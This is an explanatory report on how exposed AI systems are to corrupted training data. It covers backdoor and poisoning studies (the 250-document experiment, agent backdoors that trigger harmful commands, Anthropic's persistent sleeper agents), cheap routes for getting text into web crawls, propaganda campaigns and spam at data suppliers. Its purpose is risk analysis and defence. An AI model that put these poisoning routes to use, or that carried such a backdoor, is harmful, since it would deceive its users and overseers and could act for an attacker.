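# Which AI systems are most exposed to corrupted training data, and why

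## What exposure means and how to compare it

AI systems learn from examples. A developer gathers text, pictures, ratings or records of people's work, and a training program adjusts the model until its outputs fit these examples. The model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, sometimes billions or more. Much of the training data is human data, meaning data that comes from people, such as web text, expert-written answers, labels, rankings and user ratings. Errors in the examples can end up in the model. Training data integrity means that nobody has altered, faked or mislabelled the data, by accident or on purpose. Integrity is separate from secrecy, since a secret data set can still be full of mistakes.

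A system's exposure is how likely corrupted data is to enter it and take effect, weighted by the harm if it does. A chatbot learns from the public web, where anyone can publish, while a hospital's model may learn from a few thousand scans that a handful of staff labelled. It isn't obvious which is more exposed, and the answer depends first on how the training works.

### How a model learns, and from whom

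Language models are trained in several stages. In pretraining, the first and largest, the developer starts with a network of random numbers and trains it to predict text, mostly from the web. The result is a base model, which is generally not yet fit for practical use, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to the later stages, describes a base model as knowledge without behaviour.

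Most of the people who wrote a language model's training text never dealt with its developer. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act, reports more than 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that a model reads). The sources include Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages; pages that OpenAI's own crawler collected between about 2018 and December 2025; and private data sets from third parties.

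Many developers now add a stage called mid-training, which uses selected text heavy in mathematics, science and code. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says this stage typically uses 100 to 500 billion tokens and prepares the model for later training. The book cites an experiment in which the same later training recipe strongly improved the Qwen model but failed on Llama, because only Qwen's mid-training data had contained a lot of worked reasoning. A flaw in mid-training data might likewise show only a stage later, which would make it hard to trace.

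Developers then fine-tune the model on a much smaller, selected data set that shapes how it behaves. The human data at this stage consists largely of answers that staff, contractors or hired professionals write for the model to imitate. OpenAI reports that it worked with experienced professionals to create examples of real office work.

The next stage is training on judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, the fine-tuned model produces several answers to a prompt, and people rank or compare them to create preference data. The developer uses this data to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. The developer then trains the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. According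 to the book, production teams repeat this loop, updating preference data and reward models as they go, so the opportunity to corrupt them recurs. An AI judge can also replace the human one, and the model may then inherit the judge's biases.

For mathematics, programming and other work that a program can verify, developers use a checkable reward, which depends on whether the model's attempt passes a unit test or matches a known result. *What Broke & Why* notes that developers of systems trained this way often skip preference training entirely. People still write many of the tasks and tests. The book also points out that the method cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes. Presumably, it also cannot correct a bad behaviour that never appears on the training tasks.

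Two other sources supply data for several training stages. The first is use of the product itself. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, chats from users who allow it, and employees' use of internal versions. The second is synthetic data, which another model produces. OpenAI, for example, names GPT-5.4 as a source for GPT-5.5. Outsiders learn little beyond such lists. AIAL's *Claude Opus 5*, an assessment by an Irish research group, finds that Anthropic's summaries describe training data only at a high level.

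A retrieval system fetches documents when a user asks a question and adds them to the model's input, without changing what the model learned in training. A planted web page can mislead a model this way too, but the effect ends when the page is removed.

### Accidents and attacks

Training data can be corrupted by people who don't intend to harm the model. A tired annotator ticks the wrong box, or a contractor deceptively bills for a chatbot's answer as human writing. The chatbot's text may even be good, and the developer might have welcomed it as synthetic data, but it is falsely labeled as human writing.

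Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data a model learns from. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology distinguishes three aims of poisoning in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025).

An attacker may want to make a model worse at everything, which is general degradation. Researchers showed this in 2008 by feeding spam filters spam stuffed with words from legitimate mail until the filters blocked legitimate mail as well. A targeted attack changes the output only for a few chosen cases or for one group of people. A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when a particular cue, the trigger, is present. In the first demonstration, in 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The trained classifier then assigned any picture with that patch to the class the researchers had picked.

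Developers can notice some of these aims much more easily than others. According to NIST, general degradation usually shows in standard accuracy figures, while targeted poisoning is "notoriously challenging" to defend against. Part of the reason is that large networks have room to memorise odd examples without getting noticeably worse at ordinary ones (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*).

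Accidental and deliberate corruption are easy to separate in theory but can look alike in the data. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that a developer can hardly tell a poisoned corpus from a noisy one. NIST cites a stronger result that, without assumptions about the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. A lack of known attacks on a type of system is therefore weak evidence that there have been none. The research also focuses on attacks. NIST's taxonomy and the literature it covers exclude flaws that involve no adversary, even though accidents need no motive and can happen anywhere.

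### Six questions

To compare systems as unlike as a chatbot and a hospital's scan reader, one has to ask the same things of each.

1. Who can write to the data?
2. How many bad items does it take?
3. Does the effect survive later training?
4. Would ordinary tests show it?
5. What harm follows?
6. Who gains?

Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, propose standard measures that include efficiency, persistence and performance on clean inputs, which correspond closely to the questions about numbers, survival and tests. None of their measures covers access, harm or motive, which is reasonable for comparing attacks but leaves a serious gap when comparing systems.

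Write access extends to website owners, annotators, users who click a rating, and anyone who buys a lapsed web domain that a published data set still points to, a route that NIST describes. The ability to remove data also counts, though Fendley and colleagues observe that almost all studies involve inserting or substituting text and hardly any examine poisoning by deletion.

The poison count is the number of corrupted items in the training set, and the poison rate is their share of the set. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that the count matters more than the rate.

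The newest evidence on survival and testing is discouraging. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained three small language models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1 per cent of which came from planted documents that tied a trigger to a harmful command. They then turned each model into an agent that runs commands on a user's computer, through clean fine-tuning, clean preference training and training on checkable rewards. The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which a poisoned model does what the attacker intended. For the largest model, it was 92.0 per cent after fine-tuning, 91.3 per cent after preference training and 92.7 per cent at the end.

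Those figures are for a trigger that occurs naturally in the victim's own files. NIST's taxonomy treats backdoors as attacks that require control of both the training data and the later input, but an attacker using an everyday trigger needs to control only the training data. A rare trigger, which the attacker has to place where the agent will read it, reached only 10.5 per cent. On general ability tests after pretraining, the poisoned models of the largest size averaged 58.5 per cent and the unpoisoned one 58.3, so those scores would have given a developer no reason to suspect poisoning. Checking for the harmful command at that stage would not have helped much either, because the backdoor barely showed until fine-tuning, when the models learned the format in which agents work.

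There are some reasons to discount these results. Hu and colleagues counted a success if any one of 32 tries produced the command, reasoning that a deployed agent meets a trigger many times. A rate of 0.1 per cent here means about 100 million planted tokens, which is a lot of text, although the largest model still responded in some cases at one two-hundredth of that. The models had at most 4 billion parameters. Larger models within that range were more vulnerable, but we can only guess whether the trend continues up to commercial size.

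Harm depends mainly on what the system is allowed to do without a person checking. A backdoor that makes a chatbot print nonsense is a nuisance, while one that runs an attacker's program on a company's machines can be a disaster. Harm also depends on how long the fault goes unnoticed.

Hackers are not the only people who may gain from corrupting training data. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* reports on the Pravda network, a set of pro-Russian websites and accounts that tried to get chatbots to repeat propaganda. Follow-up research found popular chatbots citing its sites, though a citation may reflect retrieval rather than training. TechRadar's *Anti-AI activists want to corrupt the data models learn from* covers a movement that wants to make ChatGPT and Gemini useless. Others act in what they see as self-defence, though good motives make little difference to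 what the model learns. Segre's *Envenenar la IA* describes Nightshade, a tool from researchers in Chicago that invisibly alters an artist's images so that a model trained on them confuses, for example, dogs with cats. *TextCloak* (2026) offers owners of text a way to protect it from unauthorised fine-tuning.

### Expected loss

The answers combine in a simple relation, taken over some fixed period such as a year:

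expected loss = (chance of an attempt × chance that the corruption enters and survives × harm) + expected loss from accidents

An attacker's motive affects how likely an attempt is. The chance that it works depends on whether the attacker can add or change training data, how many corrupted items are needed, and whether their effect survives later training. Testing counts twice because it can stop corrupted data before release and shorten the damage afterwards. Accidental corruption has to be counted separately because it requires no motive.

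In a hypothetical example, a restaurant-recommendation app retrains every week on ratings that anyone with an account can submit. An electricity company's model, which forecasts demand and helps control the grid, learns from records that only a few vetted engineers can edit.

| Per year (invented figures) | Restaurant app | Grid model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attempt | 90% | 5% |
| Chance that corruption enters and survives | 50% | 4% |
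| Harm if it does | $200,000 | $500 million |
| Expected loss from attacks | $90,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Expected loss from accidents | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| Total | $110,000 | $1,100,000 |

A successful attack on the app is 225 times as likely as one on the grid model, but the grid model's expected loss is ten times as high. Someone who ranked the two by how easily bad data gets in would wrongly protect the app first.

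The example also shows how much the comparison depends on figures that nobody has. If saboteurs tried the grid once in two thousand years instead of once in twenty, the two totals would be equal. For real systems, the chance of an attempt is mostly guesswork. The factors are also not independent, because the potential for great harm attracts attackers and tight access deters them. An average also hides how losses are spread over time. The app loses a little in most years, whereas the grid company would on average go five centuries without a successful attack and then lose half a billion dollars. The relation is more useful for finding which guess a ranking depends on than for producing a reliable number.

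### Thieves and saboteurs

Valuable data and valuable systems attract different people. A thief, such as a rival developer stealing a set of expert-written answers, wants all the data to be correct and has no reason to alter the original. Saboteurs target valuable systems and want to spoil their data, which may be worth nothing to anyone else, as with the electricity company's demand records, which hardly anybody would pay for.

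The security paper *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) also separates an adversary's ability to read an asset from the ability to change it. It calls the data set the most critical asset of any AI system, but says that even complete control over the training data gives only influence over the model, because the data affects the model indirectly, through training. Leaks from data suppliers such as Scale AI and Mercor, which hire people to write and grade training data, are mainly evidence of the ability to read, and do not show that anyone changed anything.

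Still, stealing data can help an attacker tamper with it. NIST notes that an attacker who cannot alter the data may still need to see it to design a stronger attack, and a single break-in can let an attacker both read and alter it. The defences against theft and tampering overlap only in part. Encryption prevents unauthorised people from reading the data. NIST recommends guarding against tampering by having whoever publishes a data set also publish a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does, so that a developer can check the download. The developer can use the hash to detect changes made after the publisher computed it, but not a document that was already false when the crawler collected it or a label that an annotator deliberately got wrong.

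## Language models trained on the open web: the 250-document experiment

Some web pages are already false when a crawler collects them, often through honest error, as with bad medical advice. Developers could long assume that the size of the web protected their models from deliberate corruption. If an attacker has to control a fixed share of the training text, say one word in a thousand, the amount they must write grows with the training set and becomes impractical for the largest models.

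In October 2025, Alexandra Souly, Javier Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, which describes an experiment that removed much of that reassurance.

### Seventy-two models

Souly and colleagues trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for making good use of a fixed computing budget, so the smallest model learned from 12 billion tokens and the largest from 260 billion. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, to separate the effect of model size from that of data size. For each of the eight resulting combinations, they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training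 data at random positions and repeated each setup with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. A model that learns this pattern should write normally until the trigger appears, then produce gibberish.

The team tested this on 300 prompts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the output, a measure of how improbable its tokens are. A rise of more than 50 means visibly broken text. With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size ended training with a rise of more than 200. With 100 documents the attack failed. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the largest model:

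250 documents × 1,680 tokens = 420,000 tokens

420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.00016 per cent

The 250 poisoned documents made up about 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training data, or one token in about 620,000. They made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's. The attack worked about equally well across the range of model sizes, even though the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest.

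Because gibberish is a crude behaviour, the team tested a second one on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers published its intermediate checkpoints. They resumed its pretraining from the halfway point and mixed in documents whose text switches from English to German after a trigger of three Latin words. They chose language switching partly because they could measure it immediately. A backdoor against safety training, by contrast, shows only after the model has had safety training, because a base model will continue a harmful text harmfully with or without a trigger. At poison rates from 0.1 to 5 per cent, the attack success rate again depended on the number of poisoned samples and hardly at all on the poison rate.

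"Near-constant" means that the number of poisoned samples needed barely changes as the training set grows, but a different behaviour may well need a different number. In one variant, the team gave Pythia whole batches of poisoned samples (a batch is the text a model processes between two adjustments of its parameters). They started from three different points in its training, and each time the backdoor was strong after four batches. At 1,024 samples a batch, that is about 4,100 samples, sixteen times as many as the gibberish took. Part of the difference came from the dense packing, since the team also found that the model learns less from each sample when poisoned samples are packed closely together.

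When the team continued training Pythia on clean text, the backdoor faded slowly. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they declined to say why because they had only three cases to compare. Just after being poisoned, Pythia sometimes switched to German in response to phrases that only resembled the trigger. Further training on clean text soon stopped this but left much of the backdoor in place. Poison that arrives early in training may therefore leave a backdoor that is weaker but harder to find by accident.

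Fine-tuning followed the same rule at a smaller scale. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. Raising the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. They then used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to plant the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo. In training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, success passed 80 per cent somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. The curve they fitted to those runs is

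attack success rate = (2 / n)^(0.9^b)

where n is the size of the training set and b the number of poisoned examples in it. On this curve, going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 costs the attacker about five more poisoned examples, whatever success rate the attacker wants. The team warns that other formulas would fit nearly as well. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), a separate study of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, also found a threshold near 50 examples whatever the size of the set.

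The learning rate, which sets how far each batch moves the parameters, and the order of the training data both mattered more than the amount of clean data. When the team raised the learning rate sixteenfold for GPT-3.5-turbo, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80 per cent success fell from 90 to 20. The backdoor almost disappeared when Llama was trained on all the poisoned examples first and then on 100,000 clean ones.

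### Why the count could matter more than the share

If one batch in a thousand contains a poisoned document, that batch pushes the model towards writing gibberish after the trigger. The other 999 batches don't contain the trigger, so nothing in them directly counteracts that push. Doubling the clean text therefore mostly adds text that doesn't affect the backdoor. The slow fading in Pythia suggests that clean text does weaken a backdoor slightly, because adjustments the model makes for other reasons gradually disturb it.

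Souly and colleagues' second explanation is that larger models learn more from each example, which makes up for the dilution. That may be part of the reason, but it can't be all of it, because the 600-million-parameter model gave similar results on half and on double the usual data, with no change in model size.

If the first explanation is right, the rule should fail when ordinary text does work against the poison. General degradation is the obvious case, since every clean sentence teaches the model to write better. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured it by training models on text with a controlled share of random corruption and comparing each with a clean twin. They used much higher poison rates than backdoor studies do. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text, Δ, followed a power law:

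Δ ≈ C × (poison rate)^a

Under a smooth theory of training, a would equal 2, so a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. Halder and colleagues measured exponents that were not whole numbers and that varied with model size and length of training, a pattern their theory aims to explain. Damage of this kind depends on the share of bad text, so the size of the web still protects against it.

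### Later training, worse behaviour, larger models

The 250 documents only taught the models to produce gibberish. The models also didn't go through the stages that turn a base model into a product, and the largest, with 13 billion parameters, was much smaller than a frontier model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) rightly objects that the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complicated way of stealing data. Souly and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits.

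They did run one small test of later training. As a stand-in for safety training, they took the models that switched to German and fine-tuned them on German questions with English answers. In Pythia the backdoor nearly vanished. In GPT-3.5-turbo about 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30 per cent. The test favoured the defender, because the fine-tuning practised exactly the behaviour that the backdoor broke. Even so, the results mean that Hu and colleagues, whose poisoned agents appeared in the previous section, are mistaken to cite the 250-document paper as evidence that such backdoors survive.

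*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024), published a year earlier, gives better evidence that poisoning can survive later training. The team pretrained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent were poisoned, then gave them clean fine-tuning and preference training. They planted four behaviours separately. Three left a measurable effect in the finished chatbots: producing gibberish after a trigger, repeating a confidential prompt after a trigger, and a standing preference for one product or one false fact over its rival. The fourth, giving harmful answers after a trigger, did not survive. The gibberish backdoor lasted even when only 0.001 per cent of the training set, about a million tokens, was poisoned.

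In 2026, Hu and colleagues reported that the success of an attack planting a harmful command depended heavily on how the poisoned documents were written. Some documents showed sample dialogues in which the assistant gives the command. Others stated in ordinary prose, as a software changelog might, that a certain kind of file path calls for it. In the largest model, after all later training, the prose version succeeded on 92.7 per cent of prompts and the dialogues on 3.2 per cent. The team's explanation is that later training replaces the model's habits of reply but doesn't change what it has learned as fact. The prose version is also harder to filter out of training data, because it has no distinctive format.

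The prose version still produced the command about half the time when given one try instead of the 32 the team allowed. However, the attack used roughly 500,000 documents. When the team cut this to 2,500, ten times the number that reliably produced gibberish, and used the rarer and weaker trigger, the agent gave the command on only 1.4 per cent of prompts in one training run. With 50,000 documents the figure was 0.8 per cent, so figures this low are mostly noise.

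Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted opinions instead, such as the view that Citroën is better than Renault. Their largest model had 1.3 billion parameters. At the lowest poison rate, it favoured the planted side 11 percentage points more often than a clean model. After ordinary fine-tuning, the difference fell to about 2 points.

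Each of these four studies saw an effect from a million poisoned tokens or fewer:

| Study | Largest model | Planted behaviour | Low dose that had an effect | After later training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | 13 billion | Gibberish after a trigger | 420,000 tokens | Not tested |
| Zhang and colleagues | 7 billion | Gibberish after a trigger | 1 million tokens | Survives |
| Hu and colleagues | 4 billion | Harmful command after a trigger | 500,000 tokens | 1.4% of prompts |
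| Graf and colleagues | 1.3 billion | Preference for one company | 520,000 tokens | Falls from 11 points to 2 |

About half a million poisoned tokens can be enough to change a model's behaviour, and sometimes far fewer will do. In Graf's smallest model, with 65 million parameters, about 26,000 tokens shifted preferences by 3 points before fine-tuning. Whether the effect lasts into the finished model seems to depend on what the later training covers. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that, in models of up to 8 billion parameters, about 90 poisoned examples planted a backdoor that unlocked harmful answers more than 90 per cent of the time. A clean round of preference training on harmless behaviour then disabled it. Hu and colleagues drew their preference data from the same public collection, but their backdoor survived, presumably because comparisons of polite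 and harmful chat have nothing to do with file paths. The result for Zhang's harmful-answer trigger also fits this pattern.

This pattern has exceptions. Graf's fine-tuning data had no obvious connection to French cars, yet the planted preference faded. Conversely, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2024 that backdoors they had fine-tuned into a Claude model persisted through safety training aimed at bad behaviour.

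The studies disagree on the effect of model size. The attack of Hu and colleagues grew stronger with scale, from 13.1 per cent in their smallest model to 51.9 and then 92.7 per cent in larger ones. Graf's effect, after fine-tuning, was weaker in the larger models than in the smaller ones. The difference may arise because Hu and colleagues studied a triggered action and Graf a general leaning, but it would be rash to extend either trend to a model a hundred times larger. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for detecting backdoors, includes a model with 70 billion parameters, but its backdoors were planted by fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how training on corrupted web text would affect a model of that size.

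### Getting text into the crawl

In all these experiments, the researchers put the poisoned data into the training set themselves. An attacker has to get it in through the web, and in 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed two cheap ways to do this.

The first method is to buy expired domains that a data set still links to. Some public data sets, including the image collection LAION-400M, consist of links, so everyone who downloads the contents after the purchase gets whatever the new owner has put there. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a review of threats to generative AI, puts the cost of controlling 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M (some 40,000 entries) at about $60.

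The second exploits the regular schedule on which Wikipedia publishes complete copies of itself. Developers usually download these copies instead of crawling the site page by page. An attacker who edits an article shortly before it is copied gets the false version into the permanent copy, even if a volunteer corrects the live page minutes later. According to Zhang and colleagues, Carlini's team estimated conservatively that an attacker could alter 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia this way. It is less clear how much of a training set that would be. Souly and colleagues put it at about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, an open training corpus, but Graf and colleagues count the whole of Wikipedia as only 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma's third version. The two figures use different units and editions of Dolma, but the first still looks high.

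Both routes rely on known weak spots, which the people who run the data sets can guard. Graf and colleagues asked about a more ordinary one, the comment box under an article. To avoid spamming real sites, they took pages from the Common Crawl archive, replaced existing comments with poisoned ones, and ran the pages through the published cleaning process for Dolma. They found comment sections on 3.4 per cent of about 182,000 pages. The software that extracts text from a page kept 71.9 per cent of the planted comments, and 5.5 per cent of those pages passed the filters for language and quality:

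3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% ≈ 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 into the training set, which automated posting could easily do. The attacker could need far fewer attempts by skipping pages without comments, which account for most of the failures. Among pages with comments, the chance of getting through is about 4 per cent, so about 6,300 posted comments would be enough.

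There are several reasons for doubt. The test comments averaged under 40 words, so 250 of them come to perhaps 12,000 tokens, compared with 420,000 in the original experiment. Many sites block automated posting in ways that an archived page doesn't show. Commercial developers may also filter more strictly than Dolma's makers. Some have a model rewrite web text before training. When Graf and colleagues tried this, it removed gibberish triggers but preserved about two-thirds of planted opinions. The team also examined advertisements, which failed completely because the plain page that a crawler saves doesn't include the words of an ad.

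### Poison Fountain

At least one group has set out to do this openly. In January 2026, self-described industry insiders launched the Poison Fountain campaign. According to Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026), they ask website owners to add links that lead AI crawlers to pages of deliberately wrong information. The Register's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them* quotes an anonymous informant at a large US technology company and reports that the 250-document paper inspired the project.

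If so, the organisers drew the wrong lesson from it. The paper's models wrote normally unless the trigger appeared, so a few hundred documents had taught them only a single hidden behaviour. Poison Fountain aims to make models worse in general, and Halder and colleagues found that the share of bad text matters for that. To reach even 0.1 per cent of a training set of 10 trillion tokens, the campaign would need to place about 6 million pages as long as the paper's documents and get them past the filters. It could do more harm on obscure subjects, where a few hundred wrong pages might make up most of the available text. Publicity also makes the campaign less likely to succeed, because developers now know to look for its pages.

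### The Pravda network

The best-documented attempt to influence chatbots through the web is the pro-Russian Pravda network, which is unrelated to the newspaper. It comprises about 150 websites and published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. Almost all of its content is recycled from Russian state media and sympathetic commentators. Few people read it, and The Decoder cites traffic data that give one of the sites fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The American Sunlight Project concluded that the articles are meant for machines, and its researchers call the practice "LLM grooming" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

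Estimates of how well this works vary widely. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated falsehoods about a third of the time when asked about 15 false stories the network had spread. In October Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reported a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published by the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review. They put 13 prompts on Kremlin-linked themes to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. According to a summary by UTS (2025), 5 per cent of the answers repeated disinformation and 8 per cent referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites.

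Differences in the questions probably explain much of the gap. NewsGuard picked stories that the network was known to push. An Al Jazeera opinion piece, *Is Russia really 'grooming' Western AI?*, argues that two-thirds of NewsGuard's prompts were designed to elicit falsehoods or assumed they were true, and that NewsGuard counted answches that merely urged caution as disinformation. NewsGuard also didn't release its prompts, so nobody can repeat the audit. The later study is more open about its methods but small, and companies had half a year between the two to fix their products. A third is a fair guess at the rate for chatbots under hostile questioning in early 2025. For questions that people actually ask about Russia and Ukraine, 5 per cent is the better guide, and the rate for all questions must be far lower.

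Alyukov and colleagues also dispute the cause. They think chatbots cite such sites when reputable sources have published little on a question, which researchers call a data void. If a user asks about an invented scandal in a village that no newspaper covers, the only matching pages may come from the sites that made it up. Maristany de las Casas (2025) notes in *Talking points* that hostile states may target such gaps on purpose, so both explanations can be true.

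Neither study shows that a model learned anything from Pravda in training. A chatbot with web search can pick up a false claim through retrieval, and most of the evidence suggests that this is what happened. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) mentions training data in its headline, but it quotes NewsGuard as writing that the network infiltrates the "retrieved data" of chatbots.

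The dates support the same conclusion. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's digital forensics group, found only 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in all of Common Crawl in November 2024. The chatbots that NewsGuard tested a few months later can hardly have learned much from so few articles, although other language editions and the developers' own crawlers may have supplied more.

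Corrupting what a chatbot retrieves is also much quicker than corrupting its training data. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* recounts how a technology journalist wrote a web page naming himself the best hot-dog eater in his profession. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating the claim. They must have found the page by searching, not through training as Schneier's title suggests, because no developer retrains a large model overnight.

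Retrieval has advantages for an attacker because it takes effect within a day and needs very little text. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* cites an attack in which five planted documents per question succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. But the chatbot's operator can end such an attack by blocking the site. Poisoned training data must get through the filters and has no effect until the next model is trained. If it does affect that model, and the model is published, any company or army that builds on it inherits the problem, with or without web search. Ordinary fine-tuning often weakened planted behaviour in the experiments above, so DFRLab's claim that the only cure is a complete and very expensive retraining is too strong. Still, a developer would first have to know that there was something to remove.

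State propaganda gets into models. DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta, the opening of a 2023 article by the Russian broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model completed the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. Yet the same test recovered nothing from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages, so archived text doesn't always end up in the model. Sites in a Chinese network loaded their text with scripts, which Common Crawl's program doesn't run, so the archive holds their pages without the text.

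The Pravda network has no such handicap. By November 2025 Common Crawl held about 40,000 of its English pages, which is 160 times the 250 documents in the experiment but a tiny share of the crawled web, since one monthly crawl contains around 2 billion pages. If opinions behave like backdoors, the count matters rather than the share, and the results of Graf and colleagues allow a rough check. In their model with 65 million parameters, a poison rate of 0.01 per cent meant about 260,000 poisoned tokens and shifted preferences by 9.5 points. In their model with 709 million, a rate of 0.001 per cent meant about 284,000 tokens and shifted preferences by 11.1 points. The rates differ tenfold while the counts and effects are close, which suggests that count matters for opinions as well, at least before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the shift in the larger model was only 1.5 points.

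Those were narrow commercial preferences in small models, whereas the web contains an enormous amount of text that contradicts Pravda's claims about the war in Ukraine. If training on Pravda's pages does affect models, the effect is most likely to appear on minor claims that nobody has rebutted, and in languages with less training text. DFRLab could not test for it, because Llama 3.1's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. Anyone could repeat the test on a large open base model whose data runs to the end of 2025.

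## Data written by paid experts: Scale AI and Mercor

Developers have more control over the fine-tuning data they pay for than over text from the web. They choose whom to pay, set the instructions, and can reject bad work or drop a supplier. An outsider can't add to this data by publishing a web page and waiting for a crawler to collect it. The data is still vulnerable because developers buy much of it through suppliers, which recruit thousands of people the developers never meet.

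### What laboratories buy

The best-known suppliers are the American companies Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor. Mercor recruits engineers, lawyers and doctors and pairs them with laboratories that need human judgement to train their models (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*). The leading laboratories each spend roughly $1 billion a year on annotated data, according to *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, a paper by Hovde (2025) for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

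The simplest product is an expert answer, such as a tax lawyer's explanation of how tax applies to the sale of an inherited house. Suppliers also sell rankings of the model's answers.

Another product is the scoring rubric, a list of what a good answer must contain. For a question about chest pain, a rubric might give five points for telling the patient to call an ambulance and take off three for recommending a drug without asking about allergies. During training, another model can use the rubric to score thousands of attempts at the question. A mistake in the rubric changes the score of every one of those attempts, while a mistake in an expert answer adds only one bad example to the training data.

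Suppliers of training data also write tests for evaluating models. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody (2026), writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that laboratories and ordinary companies use the same network of experts for both training and evaluation. If these experts share a misconception, it can end up in both the training data and the test, and the model will pass despite having learned the error.

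A few firms serve most of the market. Foody claims that Mercor has supplied "every frontier lab". NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* reports that Mercor has more than 100 customers and took $250 million in gross sales in its latest month. Scale AI used to work for OpenAI, Google and xAI at the same time. Hovde notes that some customers began to doubt Scale AI's neutrality and looked elsewhere when Meta bought 49 per cent of it in 2025 for about $14 billion.

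Laboratories that share a supplier mostly order data made for them, so they usually receive different data. But they share the supplier's recruiters, software and annotators, so a person who cheats on one laboratory's project may be working on a competitor's the next day.

### Spam at Scale AI

In the best-documented failure at a supplier, apparently nobody intended to harm a model. Scale AI ran a programme called Bulba Experts to help train Google's AI systems, and was supposed to staff it with specialists. Inc. magazine obtained internal documents covering March 2023 to April 2024, which Landymore summarises in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*. The documents describe contributors who submitted gibberish, incorrect information and "GPT-generated thought processes".

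Former contractors told Inc. that many of these people got paid anyway. Some whom the company had caught came back by using a VPN, which hides a user's location. A former manager who reviewed submissions said that customers asked for contributors with certain degrees, but nobody verified the degrees. The manager also said that the department that assigned workers once sent the team 800 spammers in a single batch. Among other measures, Scale AI refused contributors from whole countries, including Kenya and Pakistan, and advised supervisors to run submissions through ZeroGPT, a program that tries to detect chatbot text.

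A Scale AI spokesperson called the story inaccurate and said the company had clear safeguards to detect and remove spam before anything went to customers. That claim is compatible with the documents, which cover the work Scale AI received before any such filtering. If reviewers were as overwhelmed as the former manager says, some spam probably got through, but nothing published shows how much, or whether Google had its own checks. Landymore wonders whether the spam could explain the poor quality of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. There is no evidence that it does, and bad web pages are a simpler explanation because the summaries rely on pages retrieved from the web.

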